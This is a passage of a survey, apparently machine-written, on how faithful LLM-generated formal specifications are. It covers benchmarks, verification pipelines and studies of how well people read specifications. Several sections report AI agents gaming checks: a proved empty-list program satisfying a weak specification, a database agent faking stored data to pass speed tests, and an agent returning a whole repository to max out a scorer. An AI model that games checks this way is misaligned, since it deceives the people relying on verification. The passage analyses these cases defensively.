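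What happened with the missing transpose also happens with correct statements. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate 227 statements from university textbooks, mostly undergraduate, into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In a random sample of another system's translations, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

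The study's main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library, request a draft from a specialised translator and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but were accepted for only 57.7%. (Tolmach and Klaus quote slightly higher figures from the same study, 89.5% and 60.5%.) Human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but were not accepted. They confirmed 54 as errors and considered the other 13 faithful, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong.

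One of the 54 concerns a set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses. The textbook statement is that such a set, if it isn't empty, contains the identity matrix. Most people would take "closed under inverses" to imply that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Lean's library assigns an inverse to every matrix, using the zero matrix when the original isn't invertible. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation, although it doesn't contain the identity. Every word of the textbook sentence has a counterpart in the Lean text, and the error comes from Lean's definition of "inverse". The reviewers disagreed, giving scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

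Zhang and colleagues measured what each of the agent's tools contributed by switching them on and off. Without tools, GPT-5.2 compiled 54 of the 227 statements, and 45 of those were accepted as faithful. With Lean's error messages alone, it compiled 203, of which 127 were accepted. The feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful statements, but it also raised the number that compiled without being accepted from 9 to 76, and the accepted share of compiled statements fell from 83% to 63%. Successful compilation is therefore weaker evidence that a statement is faithful when the model can keep trying until it compiles.

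A high number of attempts is a warning sign. Among the runs with feedback, those that took one or two steps produced an accepted translation 82.9% of the time, while those that took 19 to 24 steps did so only 11.5% of the time. Longer runs probably also involve harder statements, so repeated repairs may not be the only cause. A reviewer with little time should still start with the specifications that took the most attempts.

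### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues also tested two much more recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. The models' translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each model, compared with 20.7% for its own translations under the same conditions.

Most of the remaining gap seems to come from grading errors by the judge, GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but failed its grading, and found real errors in only 4. GPT-5.2 had marked down unusual but equivalent wordings, and once gave scores of 10 and 2 to two translations that were essentially the same. For nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proofs showed that the two statements were equivalent, so that part of the finding doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

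The arithmetic for passed checks also applies to rejections. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and 90% of unfaithful ones. If 30 translations in 100 are unfaithful, it rejects 27 of them along with 7 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1 in 100 is unfaithful, it rejects an average of 0.9 unfaithful translations and 9.9 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct. If the judge's error rates stay fixed as translators improve, most of its rejections will eventually be false alarms.

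There are reasons for caution about the figure of 4 in 54. The review missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen the statements in training. Even so, the rise from 21% to 83% is far too large for these problems to explain. All six models in the Verus-SpecGym experiment are older than these two, so its scores probably understate what current models can do.

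### Formal models of real systems

Specifying a system of many interacting parts is harder than translating a theorem. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives models the source code of eleven systems and tests whether the TLA+ specifications they write describe what the code does. The systems range from a simple lock in an operating system to databases that keep copies of their data on several servers.

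SysMoBench scores each specification in four phases. The first two check that it is valid TLA+ and that it runs. The third measures *conformance*, which is whether the specification allows what the real system does. The testers record the system running and split the recording into single steps, each made up of the state before, the action and the state after. They then check whether the specification allows each step. A specification that allowed every possible step would pass this test, so the fourth phase checks *invariants*, properties that must always hold, such as that no two threads hold the same lock.

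In the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% in all four phases on the simplest lock. On the replication code of the database etcd, it scored 100% for syntax but under 8% for conformance, and the other three models never passed the syntax check when they worked directly from the code. The SysMoBench team repeated the tests with newer models in 2026. The team's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, published by SIGOPS, reports syntax scores near 100%, but averages of about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants among leading models. Invariant scores ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 81% for Gemini 3.1.

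Many errors came from textbook patterns, as in the etcd specification that Claude copied from a research paper. Another was in Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper, whose servers elect a leader in numbered rounds. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the real code first moves the server to round 2 and then processes the message. The specification let a server process only messages from its own round or earlier, so the states that follow never arose, although the real system enters them in every election. A proof based on this specification would not rule out bugs in those states.

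Agents that can explore the code and revise their work do much better. The SysMoBench team built one, Specula, that gets full marks for conformance and invariants on all the current tasks. This is an advance on 46%, though the same people designed the tests and the agent. Full marks can also leave some behaviour unchecked, because the recordings may not include it. In one run, the recording never exercised one of a lock's actions, so the test had nothing to compare for that action.

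### Tasks that come with everything needed

A high score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model can translate requirements into specifications, but most rules are harder to translate than the benchmark tasks. A Codeforces problem fits on a page, states the allowed range of every number, gives worked examples, and has already been used in a competition where people looked for ways to misread it. A building regulation may define "corridor" in one chapter and list the exceptions in another, and there is no collection of buildings that violate it on which to test a specification. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that specifications for large software projects may expose weaknesses that single-file problems don't.

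The tests also miss errors. If a faulty postcondition accepts one wrong output in a hundred, 55 wrong outputs picked at random will miss the fault more than half the time (0.99^55 ≈ 0.58). Hacks are better than random picks because competitors aim them at likely mistakes, but those are mistakes in programs, and a model may make different ones in a specification. *FaithformBench* can miss even gross errors. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator would get a perfect score if it turned every true step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1".

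None of the experiments measures whether a model would notice a missing requirement, because the researchers chose statements that were supposed to be complete. But Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements (8%) as false as written or as having lost context when copied. Even a perfect translation of the corridor rule would allow the tenant's cabinets.

Specifications for real designs also have many clauses, and a mistake in any of them can let a wrong design pass. LeanSide's translator was faithful on 98% of the correct steps, which is excellent for a student checking a ten-line proof. At the same rate, a translation of a 300-clause building code would have about six wrong clauses, and the verifier's output would not identify them.

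## Experiments: specifications written with the design in view

Most of the translation experiments gave models a requirement or a theorem but no program. In practice, the author of a specification has often seen the program or just written it. This helps with the proof, which depends on details of the code, but it also makes it easy to specify what the program does instead of what it should do. The verifier readily accepts such a specification.

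### What the code adds

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. The models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C had 30 seconds to prove that a program met its specification. The models had to supply a precondition, a postcondition and *loop invariants*, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. Frama-C can prove very little about a loop without these invariants.

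For the 500 correct programs, Wang and colleagues varied what the models could read. When the models read both the requirement and the code, 18.5% of their specifications led to a proof. When they read the requirement and only the function's signature (the names and types of its inputs and output), 9.3% did. The rate was highest, at 22.7%, when they read the code without the requirement.

One of the problems shows why. A shape starts as a single cell and, at each step, gains every cell that shares a side with it, so the number of cells goes 1, 5, 13 and so on. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied that formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 defined the number of cells step by step, as the problem does. Frama-C then failed to prove the postcondition, because showing that the formula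 agrees with the definition takes a proof by induction. That proof would have shown that the program meets the requirement, whereas the one Frama-C found shows only that the program returns the formula in its own code. A developer who tuned the prompt for the highest acceptance rate would therefore remove the requirement from it.

### A pass that counts as a failure

For the 903 wrong programs, the models received the requirement and the code without being told that the code was wrong. A faithful specification accepts only correct programs, so if the verifier passes a wrong one, the specification is unfaithful. It may require too little to expose the bug, or the model may have copied the program's bug into the specification.

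Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications into four main groups. To illustrate them, suppose the program for the growing shape returns 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives 13 cells for n = 2 instead of the correct 5.

| Label | Verifier | Example of a postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails the program | The result is the number of cells, as the problem defines it |
| Wrong | Fails the program | The result is n² |
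| Weak | Passes the program | The result is at least 1 |
| Misled | Passes the program | The result is 2n(n + 1) + 1 |

A failed check therefore isn't proof of a good specification either, since n² also fails this program, but for a bad reason. To tell the groups apart, Wang and colleagues ran each program on up to 40 tests with its specification switched on as a runtime check. These are the results for the 903 wrong programs:

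| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not valid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| False passes (misled or weak) | 3.7% | 9.2% | 7.6% |

Each model wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5 may have done better, because many of its unclassified specifications were too complex for the runtime check.

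Only 4% to 9% of wrong programs passed, but few right programs did either: 25.2% with GPT-5.5's specifications, 14.6% with GPT-5.4-mini's and 15.6% with DeepSeek-v4-pro's. By the earlier formula, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is right by 6.9 for GPT-5.5, 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.0 for DeepSeek-v4-pro. If a program has a 50% chance of being right beforehand, a pass raises that chance to 87% with GPT-5.5's specifications but only to 61% with GPT-5.4-mini's.

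The false-pass rates would also be higher if Frama-C could prove more. Among the 193 wrong programs without loops, which are easy to reason about, GPT-5.4-mini's specifications passed 33%, DeepSeek-v4-pro's 24% and GPT-5.5's 9%. Among the 307 wrong programs with nested loops, GPT-5.5's specifications passed none, but they also passed only 5 of the 172 correct such programs. A setup that can prove very little will rarely approve a wrong program, and agents that can write long proofs remove this accidental protection.

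Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones by 111 to 74 across the three models, and by 27 to 6 for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main danger is a specification that follows the bug, rather than one that leaves something out. People who labelled 150 of the specifications by hand found a similar split, 48 to 27, although they agreed only moderately with the automatic labels on individual cases.

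The hand labels are better evidence than the automatic rule, which labels a passed specification "misled" if the runtime check stops the program often enough. If a postcondition copies the bug and the proof is valid, the program can't violate that postcondition. The check is more likely to stop a proved program because the test input breaks the precondition. Some of the "misled" specifications may therefore have been fitted to the program by excluding the inputs on which it fails.

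The earlier argument about shared errors concerned a single author who carries one misreading into both the design and the specification. In this experiment, the models hadn't written the programs, but they still copied the programs' mistakes into the specifications because they had read the programs first.

### Better prompts, and a check without proofs

Wang and colleagues tried to remedy this by having the model think about the requirement before it saw the code. In a two-stage prompt, the model first worked out the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone, then received the program and wrote the specification. Across the three models, the number of correct specifications for wrong programs rose from 676 to 680, out of 2,709. For right programs, the number of proofs fell from 277 to 248.

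Adding rounds of repair helped more. The model revised its specification using Frama-C's error messages, and a judge model could end the process even if the proof still failed. This produced 799 correct specifications for wrong programs and 364 proofs for right ones. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on wrong programs with repair than with the two stages alone (251 against 256), and its share of correct specifications peaked after the first round. A proof can fail because either the specification or the program is wrong, so a model that keeps revising the specification may bring it closer to a faulty program.

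Wang and colleagues also compared their pipeline with HoarePrompt, which applies Hoare's idea without formal logic. A model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point in the program, then uses these notes to judge whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the incorrect ones.

The study's headline comparison overstates HoarePrompt's advantage. It gives HoarePrompt an average balanced accuracy of 0.79 and the best formal variant 0.27, where chance would give 0.5. The formal score is low partly because the study counted the rejection of a wrong program as an error unless the specification was also faithful. The factors given earlier are a better measure of how far to trust an accepted program. HoarePrompt's are about 13.6 for GPT-5.5, 3.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.1 for DeepSeek-v4-pro.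 All three are higher than the formal pipeline's on the full benchmark, so an informal opinion was better evidence than a proof against a specification of doubtful quality.

The formal pipeline had fewer false passes with every model, but it did worse overall because it rejected about three quarters or more of the correct programs. The formal approach can probably do much better than this, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and relied on automatic solvers, and GPT-5.5 is a generation behind GPT-6 Astra. HoarePrompt also uses more tokens, about 57,000 per program with GPT-5.5, compared with 13,000 for the basic formal prompt.

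### Accepted with almost nothing to prove

A model that writes both the program and the specification can also leave the postcondition out. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens. They rebuilt a pipeline that another team had published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems. They then reported three levels:

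| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2: accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Level 3: accepted programs whose postcondition refers to a separately defined requirement | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example had no postcondition, only a few test cases written as "expect" statements. Dafny assumes during the proof that these statements hold, and checks them only when the program runs. It still proves that such a program terminates, for example, but not that it returns the right answer.

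The published figures also show that the verifier, Dafny, caught at most 4% of the wrong programs. Of the 1,640 programs written for HumanEval, 370 failed a stricter set of tests, but Dafny rejected only 15 programs in total. In this pipeline, passing verification was therefore almost no evidence that a program was correct.

Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading the 1.9% as the share of meaningful proofs. A missing link to a separate requirement doesn't make a check vacuous. If a function doubles a number, a postcondition in the program file stating that the result equals 2 × x is a good check, but it fails Level 3. A separately defined requirement that is always true passes Level 3 even though it checks nothing. The more informative figure is the 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs that had no postcondition.

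Their own pipeline, VCG, enforces Level 3. One agent writes the specification, another writes the program, and the pipeline certifies a component only if its postcondition refers to the specification. This closes the gap between Levels 1 and 3 but doesn't make the specification right. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed hidden tests. For instance, a requirement named "MaxCorrect" might accept any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] would satisfy it. Some failures may instead come from the translation into Rust or from the tests, and the totals don't separate these causes.

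Hidden tests can also miss a bad specification when the program is correct. In the larger set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then ran their specifications on examples of right and wrong answers, much as Agarwal and colleagues did. Only 535 of the 1,316 specifications (41%) passed every check. Most of the others were probably unfaithful specifications of correct programs. Such a specification does no harm until somebody rewrites the program and relies on the proof to catch mistakes.

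### An empty list that satisfies "sort and deduplicate"

Preventing a model from changing the specification stops it from weakening the requirements, but any gaps already there remain. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write programs and proofs to match. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding" from a loose description. They blocked the models from changing a specification (such as replacing a postcondition with "true") and from switching off the proof checker.

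One task, taken from CLEVER, asks for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its specification in Lean amounts to this:

```
for every number x:
    x is in result  if and only if
        (x is in input  and  result.count(x) == 1)
result is sorted
```

A model wrote a program that always returns the empty list, and proved it correct. For the input [5, 3, 5] and the number 3, the left side of the "if and only if" is false because 3 isn't in the empty result, and the right side is false because 3 occurs zero times in the result, not once. Both sides are false, so the condition holds. It holds for every other number for the same reason, and an empty list is sorted.

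The mistake is that the count refers to the result, which the program controls. By leaving a number out, the program makes the count zero and so cancels its own obligation to include it. The specification in fact accepts every sorted selection of distinct numbers from the input. The example in the task file is a list with six different numbers, for which 2⁶ = 64 answers satisfy the specification and only one is right. (The right answer is in the file as well, but in a comment, which Lean ignores.)

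Counting the number in the input instead would rule out the empty list for an input such as [1]. But it would also turn the specification into the drop-repeated reading from earlier. The repair is to separate the two conditions:

```
for every number x:
    x is in result  if and only if  x is in input
for every number x in result:
    result.count(x) == 1
result is sorted
```

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Weak specifications may be less common in the full set, because they are easier to satisfy and so turn up more often among the successes. The main results exclude 4,006 tasks from one source because its specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of those tasks and 17.9% of the other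 Lean tasks. The tasks differ in other ways too, but anyone comparing success rates should first compare the specifications.

### Why searching for a pass finds the gap

A person asked to sort a list would be unlikely to think of returning nothing, but an agent that tries many solutions and keeps whichever scores best can find such an answer without anyone intending it. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells a case from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a key-value store, a simple database, about six times faster, and the new version passed every test even though it no longer stored data. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one on request.

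As the earlier calculation showed, retrying until a design passes doesn't by itself raise the share of passed designs that are wrong, but keeping the best of many passing designs can. Suppose that a gap in the tests lets 1% of an agent's attempts pass by using a shortcut that is faster than any real database. With one attempt, the chance of ending up with the shortcut is 1%. If the agent makes 100 attempts and keeps the fastest that passes, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 attempts, it is over 99%.

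The check in Stoica's example was a set of tests. A proof of the postcondition that every read returns the last value stored under that key, whatever the value, would have ruled out the shortcut, but it would still have allowed others. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), the paper behind Lorica's account of the case, points out that a request to "put and get values" doesn't specify whether a value has to survive a crash. A program that never writes anything to disk would satisfy the postcondition and probably run faster than one that does.

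Shortcuts will also become harder to tell from legitimate improvements. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) argues that agents can now build a whole system for a single deployment, where engineers used to build one general system for everybody. A system built this way should exploit regular patterns in the customer's data, but a speed test can't distinguish that from illegitimately exploiting patterns that exist only in the benchmark.

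A small mistake in a scoring rule can make it exploitable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scorer that, for one day, rewarded an agent for how much of the relevant material it returned. This was useful to measure, but the scorer did not penalize irrelevant files, so an agent could get a perfect score by returning the entire repository.

If the model also writes the specification, it can pass verification without a clever program. The postcondition "true" passes every time, whereas GPT-5.5's specifications for correct programs in the experiment by Wang and colleagues passed about one time in four. Training or selecting models by acceptance rate therefore rewards weak specifications. If "true" is banned, the best choice becomes the next weakest postcondition, such as "the result is not negative". Rewarding specifications for rejecting known wrong answers would encourage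 stronger ones, as long as the model can't see those answers in advance.

### Separate authors and locked specifications

For some tasks, a locked specification removes the problem almost entirely. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), the agent must speed up an existing function, and the old function is the specification. The agent may change the algorithm and data representation, but it must prove in Lean that the new function equals the old one. Under that rule, an agent couldn't speed up the database by making up its contents, because the old version returned what users had stored. Lean-zip's round-trip requirement is looser because it leaves the compressed format open, but requiring equality works only where a trusted program already exists.

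A new program needs a new specification, and the usual proposal is to keep the specification's author separate from the program's author. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a scheme in which a person approves the specification beforehand and the agent that builds the software never sees the materials used to check it, so the agent cannot tailor the software to the check. The scheme relies on human approval and evidence from running the software to catch any difference between the specification and what people want.

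The signature-only condition in the experiment by Wang and colleagues helps to measure how much separating the specification from the code reduces the rate of successful proofs. For correct programs without branches or loops, the models did nearly as well without seeing the code, with 54% of their specifications leading to a proof, compared with 60% when they had both the code and the requirement. For programs with a single level of loops, the rate fell from 13% to under 1%, because nobody can write an invariant for a loop they haven't seen.

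Engineers could avoid most of this problem by dividing the work differently. One author writes the precondition and postcondition without seeing the code, and these are then locked. A second author, who can see the code, adds only the loop invariants. The verifier must prove the invariants too, so a false one makes the check fail rather than letting a wrong program through, provided the second author isn't allowed to add unproved axioms. The two-stage prompt came close to this arrangement, but it may have achieved so little because the model could still change the conditions after seeing the program.

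Direct measurements of the benefit of separating specification writing from design are hard to find. Wang and colleagues tested the signature-only condition only on correct programs. Running it on the 903 incorrect ones would have shown how many false passes come from seeing the code. *SWE-Proof* offers indirect evidence, since its agents benefited from a supplied specification but not from writing their own. However, the supplied specifications were known to be correct, which a separate author can't guarantee.

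In VCG, separate agents wrote the specification and the program, and 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues didn't test a single agent writing both, so it is unclear how many failures, if any, the separation prevented. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so they may well have misread the same requirements in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues that using three judges trained on similar data may cancel out random errors but does little against a behaviour that all three reward.

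## Experiments: people reading and approving specifications

If a model writes the specification, a person is supposed to read it and notice when it is wrong. Formal methods researchers often assume that people can do this but rarely check. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic, a language for stating what holds at which times. None had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

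### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, using a game of capture the flag on a small grid. A blue robot wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home while avoiding the red robots, which never move. Each specification restricted the routes blue could take, and participants had to decide whether every permitted route would win. An invented specification shows why this is difficult:

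```
at some time between steps 0 and 20, blue is at the flag
at some time between steps 0 and 20, blue is at home
```

If blue starts at home, it satisfies the second line at step 0, so it can obey the specification without winning by walking to the flag and staying there. The specification sounds like it describes a trip there and back, but a reader who pictures that trip has found only one winning route, and the question was about every route the specification allows.

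After some practice with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60. They could answer that a specification was valid, invalid because no route can satisfy it, or invalid because some permitted route loses. Participants earned 67 cents for each right answer, and the top scorers earned a further $25. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

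Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time without reading anything would have averaged 50%. (The 45% is a slightly harsh measure, because participants who recognised a bad specification but gave the wrong reason got no credit.)

Participants were biased towards approving specifications. They usually approved the valid ones, but they also usually approved those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they found one winning route. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because a specification that permits a loss is too weak.

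Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods. Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28), and these 13 were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

Participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore not the main obstacle. In the example above, both lines are in English, and the difficulty is working out what they permit together.

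*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* offers some evidence that layout can help people read specifications. In the 2024 study, people with a scientific or technical background read formulas faster and more accurately when the formulas were arranged in a hierarchy. But the study recruited only 25 people and excluded those who scored badly, so it provides little evidence about readers who struggle.

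In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried making people work through examples. Fifty-five participants each judged ten specifications. A control group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The others first had to draw routes that obeyed the specification, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For some of them, software also checked that the routes obeyed it.

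Accuracy averaged 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly. That is not clearly better than the earlier 45%, since guessing between two answers gives 50%. The scoring may have hidden some benefit, because people whose routes kept failing the software check could give up and guess, and those guesses counted as wrong. Drawing three winning routes is also a poor way to find a losing one. The experiment lasted a single session, so it didn't measure the effect of years of practice.

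### Misreading a single word

Capture the flag required people to work out the consequences of several clauses. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, found that people also misunderstand very short formulas. They tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had prior exposure to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states. Many questions concerned a panel of coloured lights, and one asked for an English translation of this formula:

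```
(red until blue) and always red
```

In LTL, "red until blue" means that blue comes on at some point and red is on in every state before that. Red may stay on afterwards. Greenman and colleagues found two common misreadings of "until", and each one changes the meaning of the whole formula:

| How the reader takes "until" | What the whole formula then means |
|---|---|
| Correctly | Red is always on, and blue comes on at least once |
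| Blue may never come on | Red is always on |
| Red must go off when blue comes on | Nothing can satisfy it |

About half of the 57 students in one round, and nine of the 11 in a later one, gave answers showing that they misread "until" as allowing blue never to come on. Everyday English encourages this misreading, since "the door stays locked until the alarm sounds" doesn't imply that the alarm will ever sound. The LTL specification `locked until alarm` requires the alarm to sound eventually, so a working lock fails the check if the alarm never sounds.

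Students mistranslated 23% to 24% of the formulas into English, and the researchers 15%. Both groups did worse at writing formulas, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers. One task was to say that the red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer amounted to this:

```
eventually (red is on, and from the next state onwards red is never on)
```

A light that turns on, off, on again and then off for good satisfies the formula, because "eventually" can refer to the last time it is on. Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers made this mistake. The mistake produces a specification that is too weak, whereas the misread lock specification was too strong.

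Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether a given sequence of lights satisfied a given formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found the same bias: people had more trouble recognising a sequence that broke the formula than one that satisfied it.

Similar findings go back to the 1990s, when Rick Vinter and colleagues studied computer scientists trained in Z, a specification notation based on set theory. As Siu and colleagues summarise it, these experts often used the shortcuts of everyday conversation instead of logic. For example, they treated a case as relevant because it mentioned the same things as a rule, even when the rule didn't apply to it. They took these shortcuts more often when a specification referred to real objects. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

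The results of a 2014 study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer seemed more encouraging, but the students, who were taking a specification course, did best on the questions that needed only recall, which are the least like a review. They answered 89% of questions about Z's symbols correctly, 79% of those about logical implications and 63% of those about incomplete operations.

### Programmers and model-written postconditions

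Postconditions for short programs should be easier to read than temporal logic, since programmers know the language. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, could judge such postconditions. Each participant saw ten functions, each with a description, working code and a postcondition written by an older OpenAI model, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it was too strong, meaning that it rejected some correct output.

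The programmers approved 74% of the correct postconditions, but also 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way, and neither general programming experience nor experience of writing assertions predicted accuracy. By the formula used earlier for passed checks, a programmer's approval multiplies the odds that a postcondition is right by 0.74 / 0.51, or about 1.45. If half of a model's postconditions are right, 59% of the approved ones are right.

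The biggest failure concerned a function that returns the sorted, distinct elements shared by two lists. With the variables renamed, the incorrect postcondition is:

```
result == sorted([x for x in first
                  if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct answer is [1]. The expression on the right goes through the first list, keeps both copies of 1 and produces [1, 1], so the postcondition rejects the correct answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. Both examples in the function's description satisfy the faulty postcondition, because neither has a repeated number in its first list.

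The postcondition is also too weak. If the program returns an empty list, every count is zero and the right-hand side is empty too, so the check passes for any input. A model exploited this gap in the sort-and-deduplicate task, and nine out of ten programmers approved the postcondition.

Experts can also miss this kind of gap. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two inputs share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required only that every element of the result occur in both inputs and that no element occur twice, so an empty list would satisfy it even when the inputs shared elements. Automated tests found this gap and other errors that the people labelling the specifications had missed.

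Kaufman and colleagues also added plain-English comments to some postconditions, expecting them to help, but the comments made no significant difference overall. Readers did significantly worse with comments that left out part of the postcondition than with exact ones, and the incomplete comments made them more confident than having no comment. The students using LeanSide did much better with English translations, but those were of their own sentences. Translating a specification back into plain language can also serve as an automatic check, which doesn't depend on a person noticing a mismatch.

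Ten other developers thought aloud while judging five of the functions. They mostly compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause, which works well for finding a missing clause but less well for finding a subtle fault in a clause that is present. When they tried an input that might break a postcondition, they usually did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. In the main experiment, people who correctly rejected an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly approved one took 97.

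The bias towards approval did not appear for every function. For one that matches parentheses, 82% of programmers caught the incorrect postcondition but only 18% accepted the correct one. Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to study comments, and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect postconditions during the analysis. But the gap is large and agrees with the earlier studies of logic.

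### Asking about cases instead of formulas

A person who can't tell whether a postcondition is right may still know what the program should return for a particular input. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) introduces TiCoder, a system that asks users about such cases. A language model writes candidate programs and tests, where each test consists of an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test, then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.

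Suppose a model has written ten programs for the request to remove duplicates. Six keep one copy of each number, and four remove every copy of any repeated number. TiCoder scores a test by counting the programs that pass and those that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. All ten programs pass the test that [1, 3, 4] stays the same, so it scores 0. Six pass the test that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4] and four fail it, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. TiCoder therefore shows the user the second test, and discards four programs if the user accepts it or six if the user rejects it. If every test split the programs evenly, seven answers would be enough to choose among 100 programs.

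The user can also reply that a test is undefined, for example when it takes the square root of −4 in a program for real numbers. This reply reveals a precondition but doesn't remove any programs.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Each task came with five candidate programs, one correct and four with bugs, and participants had to find the correct one if it was there. With all five programs and no help, they succeeded 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as pass or fail, and TiCoder removed the programs that contradicted their answers, they succeeded 84% of the time. They also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

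Part of the gain must come from having fewer programs to inspect, since correct answers left only three or four. But this would raise the success rate of pure guessing only from 20% to between 25% and 33%, so the shorter list probably doesn't explain most of the gain. The tests also gave people something concrete to reason about and run. The experiment can't separate these effects, and the 84% is a rough figure because there were only three tasks and each person used each version once.

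Examples can mislead people too. In another version of TiCoder, participants had to supply the output themselves, and success fell to 64%, which was not significantly better than no help. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 proposed for [1, 2, 4, 6] accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a proposed answer of 3. Participants did reject obviously wrong outputs in another task. When someone supplies or accepts a wrong output, TiCoder removes every correct program.

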